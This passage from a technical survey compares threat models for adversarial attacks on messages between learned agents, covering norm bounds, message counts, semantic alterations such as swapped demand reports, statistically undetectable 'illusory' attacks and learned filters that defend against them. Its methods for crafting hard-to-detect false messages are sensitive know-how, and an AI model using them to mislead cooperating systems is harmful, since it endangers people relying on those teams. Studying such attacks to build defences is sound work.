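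The model of Yu and colleagues sets no fixed limit on how many messages the attacker can change. The attacker changes each message with probability *p*, so the altered set varies from step to step and can occasionally include every message. This suits unreliable wireless channels, but a defence that needs an honest majority will sometimes lack one, even when *p* is small.

Attackers gain from coordination when the victim relies on agreement among messages. Suppose a victim receives eight messages, each suggesting an action, and takes the most common suggestion. Five are honest and split two, two and one among three sensible actions. The other three come from attackers. If the attackers act independently, they might each suggest a different bad action and lose. If they all suggest the same bad action, it wins with three votes, even though most of the messages are honest.

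The function ν acts on all the victim's messages together, so the message-count model includes coordinated attacks. Xue and colleagues exclude them because they assume that malicious agents avoid communicating with one another to stay hidden. This is plausible for separately hacked agents that would have to coordinate over the team's own channel, but not if one person controls them all or the attackers agreed on a plan beforehand. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, a single attacker became much weaker as the number of honest agents grew, but several attackers strengthened the attack by computing their changes jointly. *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* treats the attackers as a cooperative team that learns to disrupt the victims and can attack each channel differently.

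### Altering, inserting and dropping messages

Standen, Kim and Szabo treat changing a message and injecting a new one as separate attacks. The difference disappears if every agent sends exactly one message to every other agent at each step, because a receiver would expect no extra message. It matters if agents decide when to communicate, because an attacker can then make a silent teammate appear to report something.

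An attacker can also defeat a rule based on a majority by adding messages. For instance, an attacker who invents eight senders can match a victim's eight honest messages without altering any of them. Authentication stops outsiders from inventing senders.

Dropping a message usually does less harm than falsifying it, because a missing message cannot send the victim to a particular wrong place. But if teammates normally report danger, the victim may take a missing warning as a sign that the road is clear. Blocked messages therefore need to count towards C. Otherwise, an attacker could falsify three of eight messages and block two honest ones, leaving the victim with three false messages, three honest ones and no honest majority.

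### Adding limits on size and timing

Xue and colleagues discourage large changes without forbidding them. While training the attacker, they subtract a penalty from its objective,

α × (m_out − m_adv)²,

where m_out is the message the sender would have sent, m_adv is the altered message and α sets the weight of the penalty. The change from a demand report of (12, 9, 6) to (15, 5, 6) has a squared length of 25, so the penalty is 2.5 if α is 0.1. The attacker learns to make such a change if it expects to gain more than that from the team's losses. A soft penalty of this kind makes large changes rarer, but unlike a norm bound it does not rule them out.

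*Finding the Weakest Link* uses a hard limit and adds limits on the number of messages and the timing of attacks. Its formal model is the Single-Victim Communication Perturbation Adversarial Partially Observable Stochastic Game, or SVCP-APOSG, which consists of 14 elements:

{I, S, M, Â, T, Ω̂, Ô, R̂, vᵐ, Θᵐ, Δᵐ, Σₐ, Σₘ, k}

The first eight elements describe the environment, much as in a Dec-POMDP, and the last six describe the attack. I is the set of agents, S the set of states and M the message space. Â contains the agents' possible actions, and each agent chooses both an action in the environment and a message. T gives the probability of each next state. Ω̂ contains the possible observations, which include incoming messages, and Ô gives the probability of each observation. R̂ is the set of the agents' reward functions.

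| Symbol | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| vᵐ | How the attacker turns original messages into altered ones |
| Θᵐ | The tempo, which is the probability of an attack in a given state |
| Δᵐ | The greatest l_2 distance allowed between an altered message and the original |
| Σₐ | Which agent is the victim in a given state |
| Σₘ | Which of the victim's incoming messages the attacker alters |
| k | How many messages the attacker alters |

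At each step, Θᵐ determines how likely an attack is. If an attack occurs, Σₐ selects the victim, Σₘ selects *k* of its messages, and vᵐ alters them within the distance Δᵐ. Although the model is called single-victim, Σₐ can select different victims in different states.

The message-count model is nearly the special case of the SVCP-APOSG where the attacker targets the same victim at every step, *k* equals C and Δᵐ is too large to matter. In the food task, a message has eight numbers between −1 and 1, so two messages are at most √(8 × 2²), or about 5.7, apart, and any Δᵐ above that imposes no limit. But the SVCP-APOSG has no minority assumption, so the attacker can change most or all of the victim's messages.

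The total amount of interference depends heavily on how often the attacker acts. With C = 3 in the 50-step inventory task, the message-count model permits up to 150 altered messages per victim. An attacker who acts on average at one step in ten and alters three messages each time changes only about 15. If they come at the right moments, these could still do most of the damage that altering all 150 would do.

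Standen, Kim and Szabo assume that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible while keeping the attack hard to detect, which means keeping Δᵐ, *k* and the number of attacked steps low. Their threat model does not specify how to weigh damage against the risk of detection, so its users must set limits on these three quantities or choose a trade-off. It also measures the visibility of a changed message only by its distance from the original, which the receiver normally never sees.

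### Six threat models compared

In all six threat models in the table, the attacker alters messages after training, and none includes message insertion as a separate kind of attack. The entries describe the threat models as stated, except where they mention experiments.

| Work | Messages altered | Limit on size | Attacker's knowledge | Target | Aim | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Those of one or more malicious senders, which stay the same in the driving experiments | l_infinity norm at most epsilon | White-box, or a substitute network trained with intercepted messages | One victim, although senders broadcast | Errors in object detection | Yes, when there are several attackers |
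| Xue and colleagues | Those of a fixed set of malicious senders | Soft penalty on squared distance | Black-box, with learning from the team's reward | The benign agents | Lowest team return | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Up to C < (N − 1)/2 per victim at each step, in a set that may change | None | Any; the learned attacker in the experiments knows the victim's reward | One victim | Lowest victim return | Yes |
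| Yu and colleagues | Each message with probability *p*, so the set changes | None | From none to full | All receivers of the message | Less likely best actions, or a large change in action probabilities | No; the attacker optimises each message separately |
| Yuan and colleagues | Any or all, at any time | l_p norm at most epsilon; l_infinity in the experiments | White-box gradients in the experiments | Every agent | Worst case for the receivers' choice of action | One adversary covers all channels |
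| *Finding the Weakest Link* | *k* messages at each attacked step, in a set that may change | l_2 distance at most Δᵐ | Full white-box | One victim at a time, chosen by the attacker | Greatest damage with little chance of detection | One attacker chooses all *k* changes |

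## Why a bound on the size of a change misses changes of meaning

Researchers studying messages took norm bounds from image recognition, where a small bound serves two purposes. If every pixel in a photograph of a cat changes by at most one per cent of its range, the correct label is still "cat", so a network that now outputs "dog" has made a mistake. The change is also so faint that a person looking at the photograph would probably not notice it.

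The standard measure of robustness depends on the label staying the same. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, define the worst-case loss for an input x as

max over δ in S(x) of ℓ( f(x + δ), y ).

Here f is the network, y is the correct label, ℓ measures the error, and S(x) is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The label y is the same for every δ. That is reasonable if S(x) contains only faint changes to pixels, since none of them turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

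Messages differ from photographs in both respects. Thousands of pixels together show the shape of a cat, and no single pixel matters much. A demand report has only three numbers, and each is the receiver's only information from that sender about one product, so changing one number can change what the report means. The receiver also has no original to compare the report with when looking for changes, so it can only judge whether an honest sender might have sent it.

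A valid message is one that a benign sender could have sent in some situation. A semantic alteration turns one valid message into another with a different meaning for the receiver.

Sun and colleagues give three examples of realistic attacks that involve large l_p distances: replacing a word in a sentence, adding a patch to an image and shifting a signal by some bits. Shifting 18 (10010 in binary) one bit to the left, for instance, gives 36 (100100). The distance between words can be unrelated to their meaning. A common encoding represents each word as a long vector with a 1 in that word's own position and 0 everywhere else. Any two different words are then √2 apart in l_2, so replacing "clear" with "open" is as large a change as replacing it with "blocked".

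### A demand report in reverse order

In Sun and colleagues' inventory task, each of 300 buyers requests a product from a randomly chosen distributor at every step. With ten distributors, each distributor receives 30 requests on average and reports how those requests are split among the three products.

The numbers in this example do not come from the experiments. Suppose the true demand at one distributor is (18, 9, 3) and an attacker reports it as (3, 9, 18). The total is still 30, and another distributor could have seen exactly this demand. But the change is (−15, 0, 15), and its size is 15 in the l_infinity norm and √(225 + 225), or about 21.2, in the l_2 norm.

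Suppose also that the receiver estimates demand by averaging nine reports, all of which would honestly have been (18, 9, 3). (A trained network may combine them differently.) If the attacker reverses two of them, the estimate becomes

(7 × (18, 9, 3) + 2 × (3, 9, 18)) / 9 = (14.67, 9, 6.33).

The l_2 error of this estimate is 4.71. The l_2 error is a natural measure in this task because a distributor's penalty at each step is the l_2 distance between its stock and the actual demand.

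An attacker with the same two reports but an l_infinity budget of 1 can move each number in each report by at most 1, which moves each number in the average by at most 2/9, or about 0.22. The error in the estimate is then at most √3 × 2/9, or about 0.38, less than a twelfth of the error from reversing the two reports.

The budget also permits (17.6, 9, 3), which no honest distributor would send because the numbers count requests. Other permitted reports, such as (17, 10, 3), are valid but describe almost the same demand as the original. If the budget is below 1, every number the attacker changes becomes a fraction, so the attacker cannot send a valid report with a different meaning but can still send many messages that make no sense.

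A larger budget does not solve the problem. Epsilon has to be at least 15 to include the reversed report, but a budget of 15 also admits (33, 24, 18), which totals 75, and (3, 0, 0), which totals 3. In all, 14,725 reports in non-negative whole numbers lie within 15 of (18, 9, 3).

Suppose a defender trains the receiver to respond to all of these as it would to (18, 9, 3). The receiver would resist the attack only because it had stopped using the report, and it would stock up on the wrong product on a day when demand really is (3, 9, 18). A network can reasonably give the same answer for every permitted version of an image, because they all show the same object. Giving the same response to every permitted version of a message works only if none of them calls for a different response.

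A small numerical change can also matter a lot. If the true demand is (11, 10, 9) and the attacker reports (10, 11, 9), the l_infinity change is 1, but the second product now appears to have the highest demand. A distributor that can stock any mixture loses little, but one with room for a single product stocks the wrong one. How much a change matters depends on what the receiver has to decide, and a norm of the message alone cannot capture that.

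### Perm, Swap and Flip

Sun and colleagues tested three ways of altering demand reports according to fixed rules, without any training for the attacker.

- **Perm** puts the true numbers in a random order.
- **Swap** exchanges the highest demand with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. With three products, the middle number stays where it is, so the reversed report above is an example of Swap.
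- **Flip** mirrors each number around the average. If η is the average demand per product, it replaces the demand *d* with 2η − *d*.

For the report (18, 9, 3), η is 10, so Flip gives (2, 11, 17). The table compares the possible results.

| Alteration | Altered report | l_infinity change | l_2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perm, last two numbers exchanged | (18, 3, 9) | 6 | 8.5 |
| Perm, first two numbers exchanged | (9, 18, 3) | 9 | 12.7 |
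| Perm, all three numbers moved | (9, 3, 18) or (3, 18, 9) | 15 | 18.5 |
| Swap, which Perm can also produce | (3, 9, 18) | 15 | 21.2 |
| Flip | (2, 11, 17) | 16 | 21.4 |

Perm can also leave the report unchanged, which happens one time in six if all orders are equally likely. Sun and colleagues designed Swap to make the report as different as possible from the true demand. Swap gives the greatest l_2 distance of any reordering, but Flip moves the report at least as far. Flip places the new report on the opposite side of the average, at the same distance from it, and no other report with the same total and spread is further from the original.

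All three alterations preserve total demand. Perm and Swap produce valid reports because they reuse the true counts, but Flip can produce invalid ones, with negative or fractional counts. Flip makes any demand greater than 2η negative. With three products, this happens whenever one product accounts for more than two-thirds of the total, so (24, 3, 3) becomes (−4, 17, 17). If the total is not a multiple of three, Flip produces fractions, so (18, 9, 4) becomes (2.67, 11.67, 16.67).

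The learned attacker, which can only redistribute the total demand, has a similar problem. A network sets the proportions, so the reports are almost never whole numbers. A receiver that checked for whole numbers would reject most of them but accept every report altered by Perm or Swap.

A large change to a message can also make it invalid. In the food task, a simple attacker sets each of the eight numbers in a message to 1 or −1 at random. The altered message places the sender at a corner of the map with every sensor reading at the end of its range. This change is large by any norm, but few if any honest messages look like the result.

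Sun and colleagues say that l_p defences do not work against attacks like these, but their experiments do not test the claim directly. They do test adversarial training, in which the victim practises against an attacker. This often helps against l_p attacks, but the attackers in that training had no norm bound. They did not train a victim against small changes and then test it against Swap, so the argument against small bounds rests on calculations like the one above.

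### When messages come from a short list

The mismatch is clearest when agents choose their messages from a fixed list. *Finding the Weakest Link* tested norm-bounded attacks on teams that communicate by RIAL, which treats sending a message as another kind of action. Each message was one of four codewords, each a pair of numbers that were either 1 or −1.

Two codewords that differ in one number, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), are 2 apart in l_2. If both numbers differ, the distance is √8, or about 2.83. The attacker had an l_2 budget of 1, so it could move a message at most halfway to another codeword, for example to (1, 0), and could never send a false codeword. With a budget of 2 it could have sent two of the three other codewords, and with 2.83 all three. Increasing the budget between these values adds no valid messages.

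Standen, Kim and Szabo let altered messages take any real values so that they could use the same kind of attack on RIAL and on teams that share their observations. In a traffic simulation with up to 20 cars and four junctions, the attacks changed the victim's action in at least 96 per cent of attacked steps when the cars shared observations, but in at most 21 per cent when they used RIAL. In the smaller simulation, one attack on RIAL reached 61 per cent, so a message between codewords can sometimes mislead a network that has never received one.

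*Finding the Weakest Link* treats the low success rates as a sign that RIAL is robust. The rates are good evidence that small disturbances seldom change the victim's action. But they are weak evidence about how the cars would respond to a false codeword, because the attacker could not replace one codeword with another and so turn, say, "stop" into "go".

The paper also proposes, but does not test, a simple defence that replaces any message not on the list with the nearest one that is. With a budget of 1, this would restore the original codeword unless the altered message lay exactly halfway to another. The defence would force an attacker to replace whole codewords. Standen, Kim and Szabo point out that the benefit depends on the number of valid messages and the distance between them.

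The same defence stops only some attacks on the demand reports. Rounding 17.6 to the nearest whole number gives 18, which undoes the attack. Rounding leaves a false report of 17 unchanged, although that report does little harm. It also leaves the reversed report (3, 9, 18) unchanged, because that report is already valid.

### The same message on a different scale

Another difficulty is that training leaves the scale of learned vectors largely arbitrary. Suppose one team's sender transmits 0.8 and its receiver multiplies that by 5 to get 4. A second team's sender transmits 8 and its receiver multiplies that by 0.5, also getting 4. The two teams behave identically in every situation as long as messages arrive unaltered.

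An attacker with an epsilon of 0.1 can shift the result by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 in the first team and by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 in the second. The second team looks ten times as robust, although it has learned nothing about false messages. To shift its result by 0.5 as well, the attacker would need an epsilon of 1.

In general, let the sender's final layer compute Wh from its internal state h, and let the receiver's first layer apply the weights V to the message. For any positive number c,

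(V / c)(cWh) = VWh,

so multiplying the sender's output by c and dividing the receiver's weights by c leaves the receiver's behaviour unchanged. If an attacker adds δ to the message, however, the receiver's first layer now gets Vδ / c instead of Vδ. One can also scale each entry of the message by a different factor. An l_infinity bound then permits changes that are large relative to the normal variation of some entries and small relative to that of others, even though the communication is the same.

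Reordering the entries of a vector, which Tu and colleagues discuss as an obstacle to transfer attacks, does not change its l_p norm, but rescaling the vector does. Two papers that use the same epsilon may therefore have tested attacks of very different strength.

The algebra is exact when the receiver begins with a linear layer and the channel can carry numbers of any size. Many systems limit the scale, for example by forcing a network's outputs to lie between −1 and 1 or by capping a radio's power. Noise during training also helps fix the scale, because the receiver cannot decode numbers that are small compared with the noise. The noise or the permitted range then gives a reference point for epsilon.

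Where nothing fixes the scale of messages, researchers can express epsilon as a share of the range or spread of honest messages. In the StarCraft task of Pina and colleagues, a change of 0.1 would be about 0.5 per cent of the message range without their extra training goal and 1.25 per cent with it. Reporting the percentage makes comparisons fairer, but a small change can still do harm by altering what a message means.

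### Counting numbers instead of measuring them

These objections apply to bounds that keep changes small, not to every measure of change. Sun and colleagues relate their message-count model to l_0, which counts how many numbers differ. If each message has *d* numbers and the attacker completely rewrites C messages, at most dC numbers in the victim's input change. In the food task, where d = 8, an attacker who rewrites C = 3 messages can change up to 24 of the 64 numbers the victim receives.

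The reversed demand reports are a modest attack under an l_0 measure, which counts only how many numbers change, not how far each one moves. Reversing (18, 9, 3) changes two of the three numbers, so reversing two of the nine reports changes four of the 27 numbers. Rescaling the messages does not affect this count, because numbers that differ on one scale differ on every other.

An l_0 budget of dC permits every attack that the message-count model permits, but it also permits others, because the message-count model requires all the changed numbers to belong to the same C messages. In the food task, an attacker with an l_0 budget of 24 could alter one number in each of the eight messages, using only a third of the budget, and leave the victim with no intact messages. Under the message-count model with C = 3, at least five messages arrive intact.

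The grouping reflects how an attack would happen. An attacker who breaks into a drone can usually rewrite its whole message, and there is little reason to suppose that he could change only three of its eight numbers. But counting treats trivial and serious changes alike. Changing a demand from 18 to 17 uses as much of an l_0 budget as changing it from 18 to 3. This matters less than it might seem in the message-count model, because a defender prepares for the worst that C messages could contain.

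Work on adversarial images contributed to both threat models. Researchers had studied l_0 attacks on images before anyone applied the idea to messages. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier defence that gives an image classifier only a randomly chosen part of its input, and their own defence gives a policy randomly chosen sets of messages.

### What norm bounds do well

A limit on size suits disturbances that are small and affect everything at once. If a radio represents each number by the strength of a signal, noise adds a small error to every number in every message, so counting altered messages describes the noise poorly. The energy of such a signal is proportional to the sum of its squared values, so an l_2 bound corresponds to a limit on the energy that a jammer can add.

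This argument holds more for the signal than for the message the receiver recovers from it. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed systems that send learned encodings of meaning over wireless links, object that attacks over a real channel are not norm-bounded in the conventional sense. The effects of these attacks depend on the noise, the bandwidth and the way the system encodes its data. For example, if 18 is sent as the binary digits 10010, an error in the last digit gives 19 and an error in the first gives 2, though the physical disturbance may be equally weak in both cases. A norm bound therefore fits best where learned vectors are sent directly as signal strengths, and less well where the link sends digits.

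Norm bounds also make harmful changes easy to find. In projected gradient descent, the method used in *Finding the Weakest Link*, the attacker calculates which small change to the message would most increase a chosen measure of harm and takes a step in that direction. If the altered message is too far from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. The attacker then repeats the calculation from the new point. Standen, Kim and Szabo used 20 steps of size 0.1 with a bound of 1, so the attacker could reach the edge and still change direction several times.

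A gradient describes how the network responds to small changes to the current message, so the method is most reliable when the budget is small. It gives less guidance on how to get from one codeword to another, because the network's response may rise and fall in between. For short lists, an attacker can instead try every possibility. If the attacker reorders two of nine demand reports, there are 36 possible pairs and five new orders for each report in the pair, which makes 900 combinations. A computer can check these almost instantly. Free text and long learned vectors have too many possibilities to try them all.

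A size limit also makes proofs easier. Suppose a car brakes if 0.5m₁ − 0.3m₂ is greater than zero, and the current value is 0.2. An attacker who can change each of the two message numbers by at most 0.1 can lower the value by at most 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.08, so the value stays above zero and the car still brakes. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that carry such limits through all the layers of a network, although the results can be loose and the methods do not scale easily. Such proofs hold only for the changes they cover, and the one for the car does not cover a change of meaning that moves either number by more than 0.1.

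Another practical advantage of a norm bound for learned communication is that researchers can use it without knowing what the messages mean. A person can write a rule like Swap for demand reports because the three numbers have obvious meanings. With a learned vector of ten numbers, researchers may not know which changes alter the meaning, or even which messages are valid, but they can still add a small change and see whether the victim's action changes.

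An attack that succeeds within a norm bound reveals a real weakness, because an attacker who can alter the same messages in any way can also make that small change. But a team that withstands every small change may still fail when an attacker sends it a different valid message.

### Small changes to shared feature maps

The strongest case for norm bounds in communication comes from the 2021 experiments of Tu and colleagues. Each agent runs the first part of a network on its own sensor data and broadcasts the resulting feature map, a grid of numbers that represents what the network has detected in each part of a scene. The receiver combines the maps it gets with its own and runs the rest of the network to reach an answer.

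In one task, the agents see the same object from different viewpoints and have to classify it. In the other, self-driving vehicles combine what they see so that each can detect objects that its own sensors would miss. The attacker controls a sender and replaces its feature map *m* with

m + δ, where no entry of δ exceeds 0.1 in absolute value.

The attacker chooses δ within this l_infinity bound to cause as many errors as possible in the receiver's output. It can use gradients to find a good δ because the receiver's computation is a smooth function of the map.

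A single altered map, which Tu and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from an honest one, severely degraded the receiver's performance. The map did less damage when there were many honest agents, because it made up a smaller share of what the receiver combined. Tu and colleagues also found that training networks on altered maps made the networks more robust to such attacks.

A change of 0.1 can do so much here and so little in a demand report because small shifts add up and the messages differ in length. In a network that only sums its inputs with weights of 1 or −1, an l_infinity budget of 0.1 can shift the total by 0.3 for a report of three numbers and by 1,000 for a feature map of 10,000. (The map size is only an illustration.)

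An l_2 budget limits the combined change to all the numbers in a message. *Finding the Weakest Link* suggests that attacks with a fixed l_2 budget may become less effective on larger inputs, because the change is smaller relative to the input. Researchers comparing attacks on short and long messages therefore need to state the message length and the norm as well as epsilon.

Feature maps also resemble images in the ways that justified the bound. Their numbers vary continuously, and many of them jointly describe one object. Changing every number slightly does not correspond to any obvious new description of the scene, so if the receiver makes an error, the network is plausibly at fault. A pair of numbers that can each only be 1 or −1 has none of these properties.

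Even with feature maps, a small bound covers only some of the possible attacks. An attacker who controls a vehicle could broadcast a map from another street, or one with a pedestrian removed. Either map could be valid and still differ from the true one by far more than 0.1 in many places. Sun and colleagues make the general criticism that the small l_p distances studied by Tu and colleagues leave out many attack scenarios.

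The experiments show that a small change can mislead the network that reads a message, but not how much reward a team would lose by acting on the results.

### Attacks that only one model permits

Small norm bounds miss semantic alterations, but the message-count model is not more general, because it always leaves the victim with a majority of unaltered messages. If the attacker changes all nine reports in the earlier example from (18, 9, 3) to (17, 10, 4), each number moves by only 1, which an l_infinity budget of 1 allows. The message-count model rules out this attack because it permits at most four altered messages. Yuan and colleagues allow this kind of attack by letting their attacker alter every channel within a norm bound.

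The receiver's average is now (17, 10, 4), with an l_2 error of √3, or about 1.73. That is more than four times the greatest error the attacker could cause by changing two reports within the same budget, but much less than the 4.71 caused by reversing two reports. The message-count model allows that reversal for any C of 2 or more, while the norm bound rules it out.

| Attack on nine reports of (18, 9, 3) | Within an l_infinity budget of 1 | Within the message-count model, C = 4 | l_2 error in the average |
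|---|---|---|---|
| Change two reports to (17, 10, 4) | Yes | Yes | 0.38 |
| Change all nine to (17, 10, 4) | Yes | No | 1.73 |
| Reverse two reports | No | Yes | 4.71 |
| Reverse all nine | No | No | 21.2 |

A defence designed for one model can fail completely against the other. Suppose the receiver takes the median of the nine reports for each product instead of the average. Reversing two reports has no effect, because the other seven still put the median at (18, 9, 3). If the attacker shifts all nine to (17, 10, 4), the median shifts with them and the error is 1.73, the same as with the average.

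A norm bound with a large enough epsilon includes the message-count model. Numbers in the food task range from −1 to 1, so an l_infinity budget of 2 lets the attacker replace any message with any other. But if that budget applies to all the messages, the attacker controls every message the victim receives, and communication cannot help in the worst case.

A real team may face both kinds of interference, for example if an attacker has broken into two drones while radio noise disturbs the rest. A threat model for this case would allow arbitrary changes to C messages and small changes to the others. If two of the nine reports arrive reversed and each number in the other seven is off by 1, the error in the average can reach 5.87, compared with 4.71 from the reversed reports alone. Using the median instead would limit the error to 1.73, because the seven slightly wrong reports outnumber the two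 false ones.

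## When an altered message can be detected

A receiver never sees the original of an altered message, so whether it detects the attack depends on what other information it compares the message with.

Suppose two one-way roads cross at a single cell. Car A approaches from the south and car B from the west, and each sees the eight cells around it. At every step, B sends A its distance from the crossing in cells (a whole number from 0 to 7) and its next move (1 to advance, 0 to brake). B has already sent (3, 1) and (2, 1). Now both cars are one cell from the crossing and B is about to drive on, so its honest message is (1, 1) and A should brake. The attacker changes the message so that A drives on too.

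A can test the message in four ways. It can reject anything that is not a pair of permitted numbers. It can compare the message with B's earlier ones, since a car moves at most one cell per step. It can compare the message with its own view and with reports from other cars. Finally, it can check the message against what B does next.

| Message A receives instead of (1, 1) | l_2 change | Form and range | B's past messages | A's view and other senders | B's next move |
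|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9) | 0.1 | Fails | Passes if rounded | Passes if rounded | Passes if rounded |
| (1, 0) | 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| (2, 0), after the attacker also changed the previous message to (2, 0) | 1.4 | Passes | Passes | Fails, because A sees B next to the crossing | Fails |
| (6, 1) | 5 | Passes | Fails, because B was two cells away | Fails | Fails |

The smallest change is the easiest to detect, because A can reject 0.9 without any information about the traffic. The message (1, 0) differs from the original by ten times as much, but it is consistent with all the information A has when it must decide. A finds out that the message was false only when B enters the crossing and the cars collide. If a receiver checks only form and range, an attacker could just as well send (6, 1).

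Watching the sender's behaviour cannot prevent the first mistake, but it can stop a receiver from trusting the same sender again. It may work well against the malicious agents described by Xue and colleagues, which keep following their original action policies to look benign. A receiver that remembers their messages can notice when an agent announces that it will brake but keeps driving.

### What attack papers limit instead

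Attack papers often restrict an easily computed property and treat it as a substitute for stealth. Sun and colleagues clip the numbers in altered messages to a permitted range, so each number passes the range test, but the numbers may not make sense together or fit the situation. In their image task, a message is a vector of 32 learned numbers. All 32 can be within the limits even when the vector as a whole is unlike anything an honest agent would send.

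The squared-distance penalty of Xue and colleagues is weak in practice. They set its weight α to 0.001, so a change with a squared length of 25 adds a penalty of only 0.025. By comparison, the team earns 10 points for each successful catch in one of their tasks. In the one case where they compare individual messages, they describe the attacked messages as "quite different" from the originals.

*Finding the Weakest Link* also counts an attack as harder to detect if it alters fewer messages at fewer time steps. This makes sense for a detector that accumulates evidence across altered messages, but not for one that needs only a single contradiction. If A can see B beside the crossing, one report that B is six cells away is enough to reveal the attack.

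### A statistical definition

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, define detectability by the evidence an attack leaves behind. They study attacks on a single agent's observations, but the definition also suits messages, which are part of what an agent observes. Let P be the probability distribution of everything the victim observes and does in an episode without an attack, and let P_ν be the same distribution under attack ν. An ε-illusory attack

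minimises the victim's expected return, subject to KL(P ‖ P_ν) ≤ ε.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

KL(P ‖ P_ν) = average over unattacked episodes of log( P(episode) / P_ν(episode) ).

Here ε limits the statistical evidence, not the size of any change. The best possible detector adds the logarithms of these likelihood ratios and compares the total with a threshold. If the divergence is zero, no detector can do better than guessing, even if the attacker makes very large changes. Franzmeyer and colleagues call such an attack a perfect illusory attack.

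Their one-step example has two starting states, with probabilities of one third and two thirds. In traffic terms, suppose B brakes at the crossing in a third of encounters and drives on in the rest, and A knows this. If an attacker reverses every message, A hears "brake" two thirds of the time instead of one third. The divergence per message is

(1/3) log(1/2) + (2/3) log 2 ≈ 0.23

with natural logarithms. Over 20 independent encounters it adds up to about 4.6, which corresponds to typical odds of about 100 to 1 that an attack is under way.

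If the attacker reverses every "brake" message but only half of the "advance" messages, A still hears "brake" in a third of encounters, so it can't detect the attack from message frequencies. Yet two thirds of the messages it receives are false. In the original example, the victim's expected return is 1 without an attack, 0 when the attacker always deceives it and 1/6 under the perfect illusory attack, which does slightly less damage than constant deception but is undetectable.

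The altered messages are undetectable only because the example ends as soon as the victim acts. If A can see what B does afterwards, the same messages become detectable, because A's record of the episode will include pairs that never occur in honest communication, such as "brake" followed by B entering the crossing.

A small positive ε also permits attacks that are obvious but rare. Suppose an attacker interferes in one episode out of a hundred and each time leaves a contradiction that never occurs without an attack. The divergence is only −log 0.99, or about 0.01, but a victim who sees the contradiction can be certain of the attack. A low ε therefore means that an average episode contains little evidence of an attack, though individual false messages can still be easy to recognise.

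To train such attacks, Franzmeyer and colleagues penalize the attacker for detectability and increase the penalty's weight whenever the divergence exceeds ε. They report that automated detectors found the resulting attacks much harder to detect than earlier ones, and a small study with human participants suggested the same for people. The method requires training against the victim's policy, so it is less useful to an attacker who can only read and alter messages.

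### A learned attacker and a learned filter

Xue and colleagues trained an attacker and a defence against each other. In the basic attack, one randomly chosen team member becomes malicious. A small neural network, trained to lower the team's return, takes that agent's history, incoming messages and intended message as input and outputs a vector. The agent can add this vector to its intended message or send a weighted average of the two.

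They attacked three communication methods:

- CommNet, in a game where three predators hunt six prey on a 7 by 7 grid and at least two must try to catch a prey at the same time. One version has no penalty for a failed catch, and the other deducts 0.5 points.
- TarMAC, at an easy traffic junction with up to 5 cars and on a hard map with four junctions and up to 20.
- NDQ, which trains agents to send as little information as possible, in two StarCraft battles. In one of these, only a scout unit knows where the enemy is and has to tell its two teammates.

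With CommNet, the untrained attacker's messages were essentially random and did no obvious harm. After training, the attacker cut the team's return by 40 per cent without the penalty and 33 per cent with it. TarMAC's success rate fell from 99.9 to 87.2 per cent at the easy junction and from 94.9 to 88.8 per cent on the hard map, but the second drop is uncertain because the margin of error under attack was about seven points. NDQ's win rate dropped sharply in both battles.

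The defence is a filter with two parts. An anomaly detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a reconstructor tries to restore the messages that the detector flags. During training, the detector receives labels showing which messages the attacker altered, and the reconstructor receives the original messages as targets. The detector also learns from the team's reward.

With the filter, TarMAC's success rate recovered to 96.4 per cent at the easy junction and 93.2 per cent on the hard map. CommNet's return came close to its level without an attack, and NDQ's win rate was about 60 per cent in one battle scenario and 55 per cent in the other. Both parts of the filter were necessary, as performance remained poor when a random message generator replaced the reconstructor or when the filter randomly chose which message to reconstruct.

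The detector checks each message on its own, without the receiver's observations or the sender's earlier messages. In the traffic example, it could learn to reject (1, 0.9), but it could not tell a false (1, 0) from a true one because they are identical. Likewise, the reconstructor may be able to recover an honest message that has had a vector added to it, but a completely replaced message contains nothing of the original. Yu and colleagues similarly object that a useful message contains information the receiver lacks, so the receiver cannot reliably fill in what is missing.

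The filter's success may therefore depend on altered messages looking unusual. In the CommNet tests, the researchers also limited the attacker by stopping its training once the team's return had fallen to a preset threshold. When they froze the filter and trained the attacker further against it, the return fell again, by around 30 per cent in the game without the penalty and 20 per cent in the game with it. NDQ's win rate dropped significantly in the same kind of test.

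To prepare the filter for an attacker that adapts, Xue and colleagues treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game and solve it approximately. Their method, ℜ-MACRL, keeps a collection of attackers and a collection of filters. In each round it does the following:

1. It plays every attacker against every filter and records the team's average return.
2. It calculates an equilibrium for this table, which is a pair of random mixtures such that neither side can gain by switching to anything else in its collection.
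3. It trains a new attacker against the mixture of filters and a new filter against the mixture of attackers.
4. It adds both to the collections and repeats the process.

The final defence is a mixture of filters. The table compares its expected return with that of a single filter trained in the ordinary way.

| Method and task | Single filter | Mixture from ℜ-MACRL |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no penalty | 40.74 | 41.75 |
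| CommNet, penalty of 0.5 | 31.91 | 35.38 |
| TarMAC, easy junction | −4.24 | −4.08 |
| TarMAC, hard map | −9.80 | −9.33 |
| NDQ, three Banelings against a Hydralisk and a Medivac | 11.32 | 12.36 |
| NDQ, scout and two fighters against four enemies | 16.33 | 17.70 |

The mixture did better in all six cases, by about 2 to 11 per cent. With two malicious agents in a team of four, it raised NDQ's return from 15.50 to 15.86 in one battle and from 17.03 to 18.39 in the other. These gains are modest, and they were measured against attackers that the training process found, so a stronger attacker might still exist.

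### Judging a message by what the receiver knows

Yu and colleagues use the receiver's own evidence to assess messages. In their example, an agent has searched a place and found nothing, then receives a message that the target is there. Their framework, Active Defense Multi-Agent Communication (ADMAC), reduces the influence of such a message on the agent's decision rather than discarding it outright.

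In ADMAC, the receiver first gives every possible action a score based on its own observations and memory. Each message then adds to or subtracts from these scores:

total scores = own scores + sum over messages of (weight × message's scores)

A network called the reliability estimator computes the weight, which lies between 0 and 1, from the message and the receiver's current observation and memory. The action probabilities are the softmax of the total scores.

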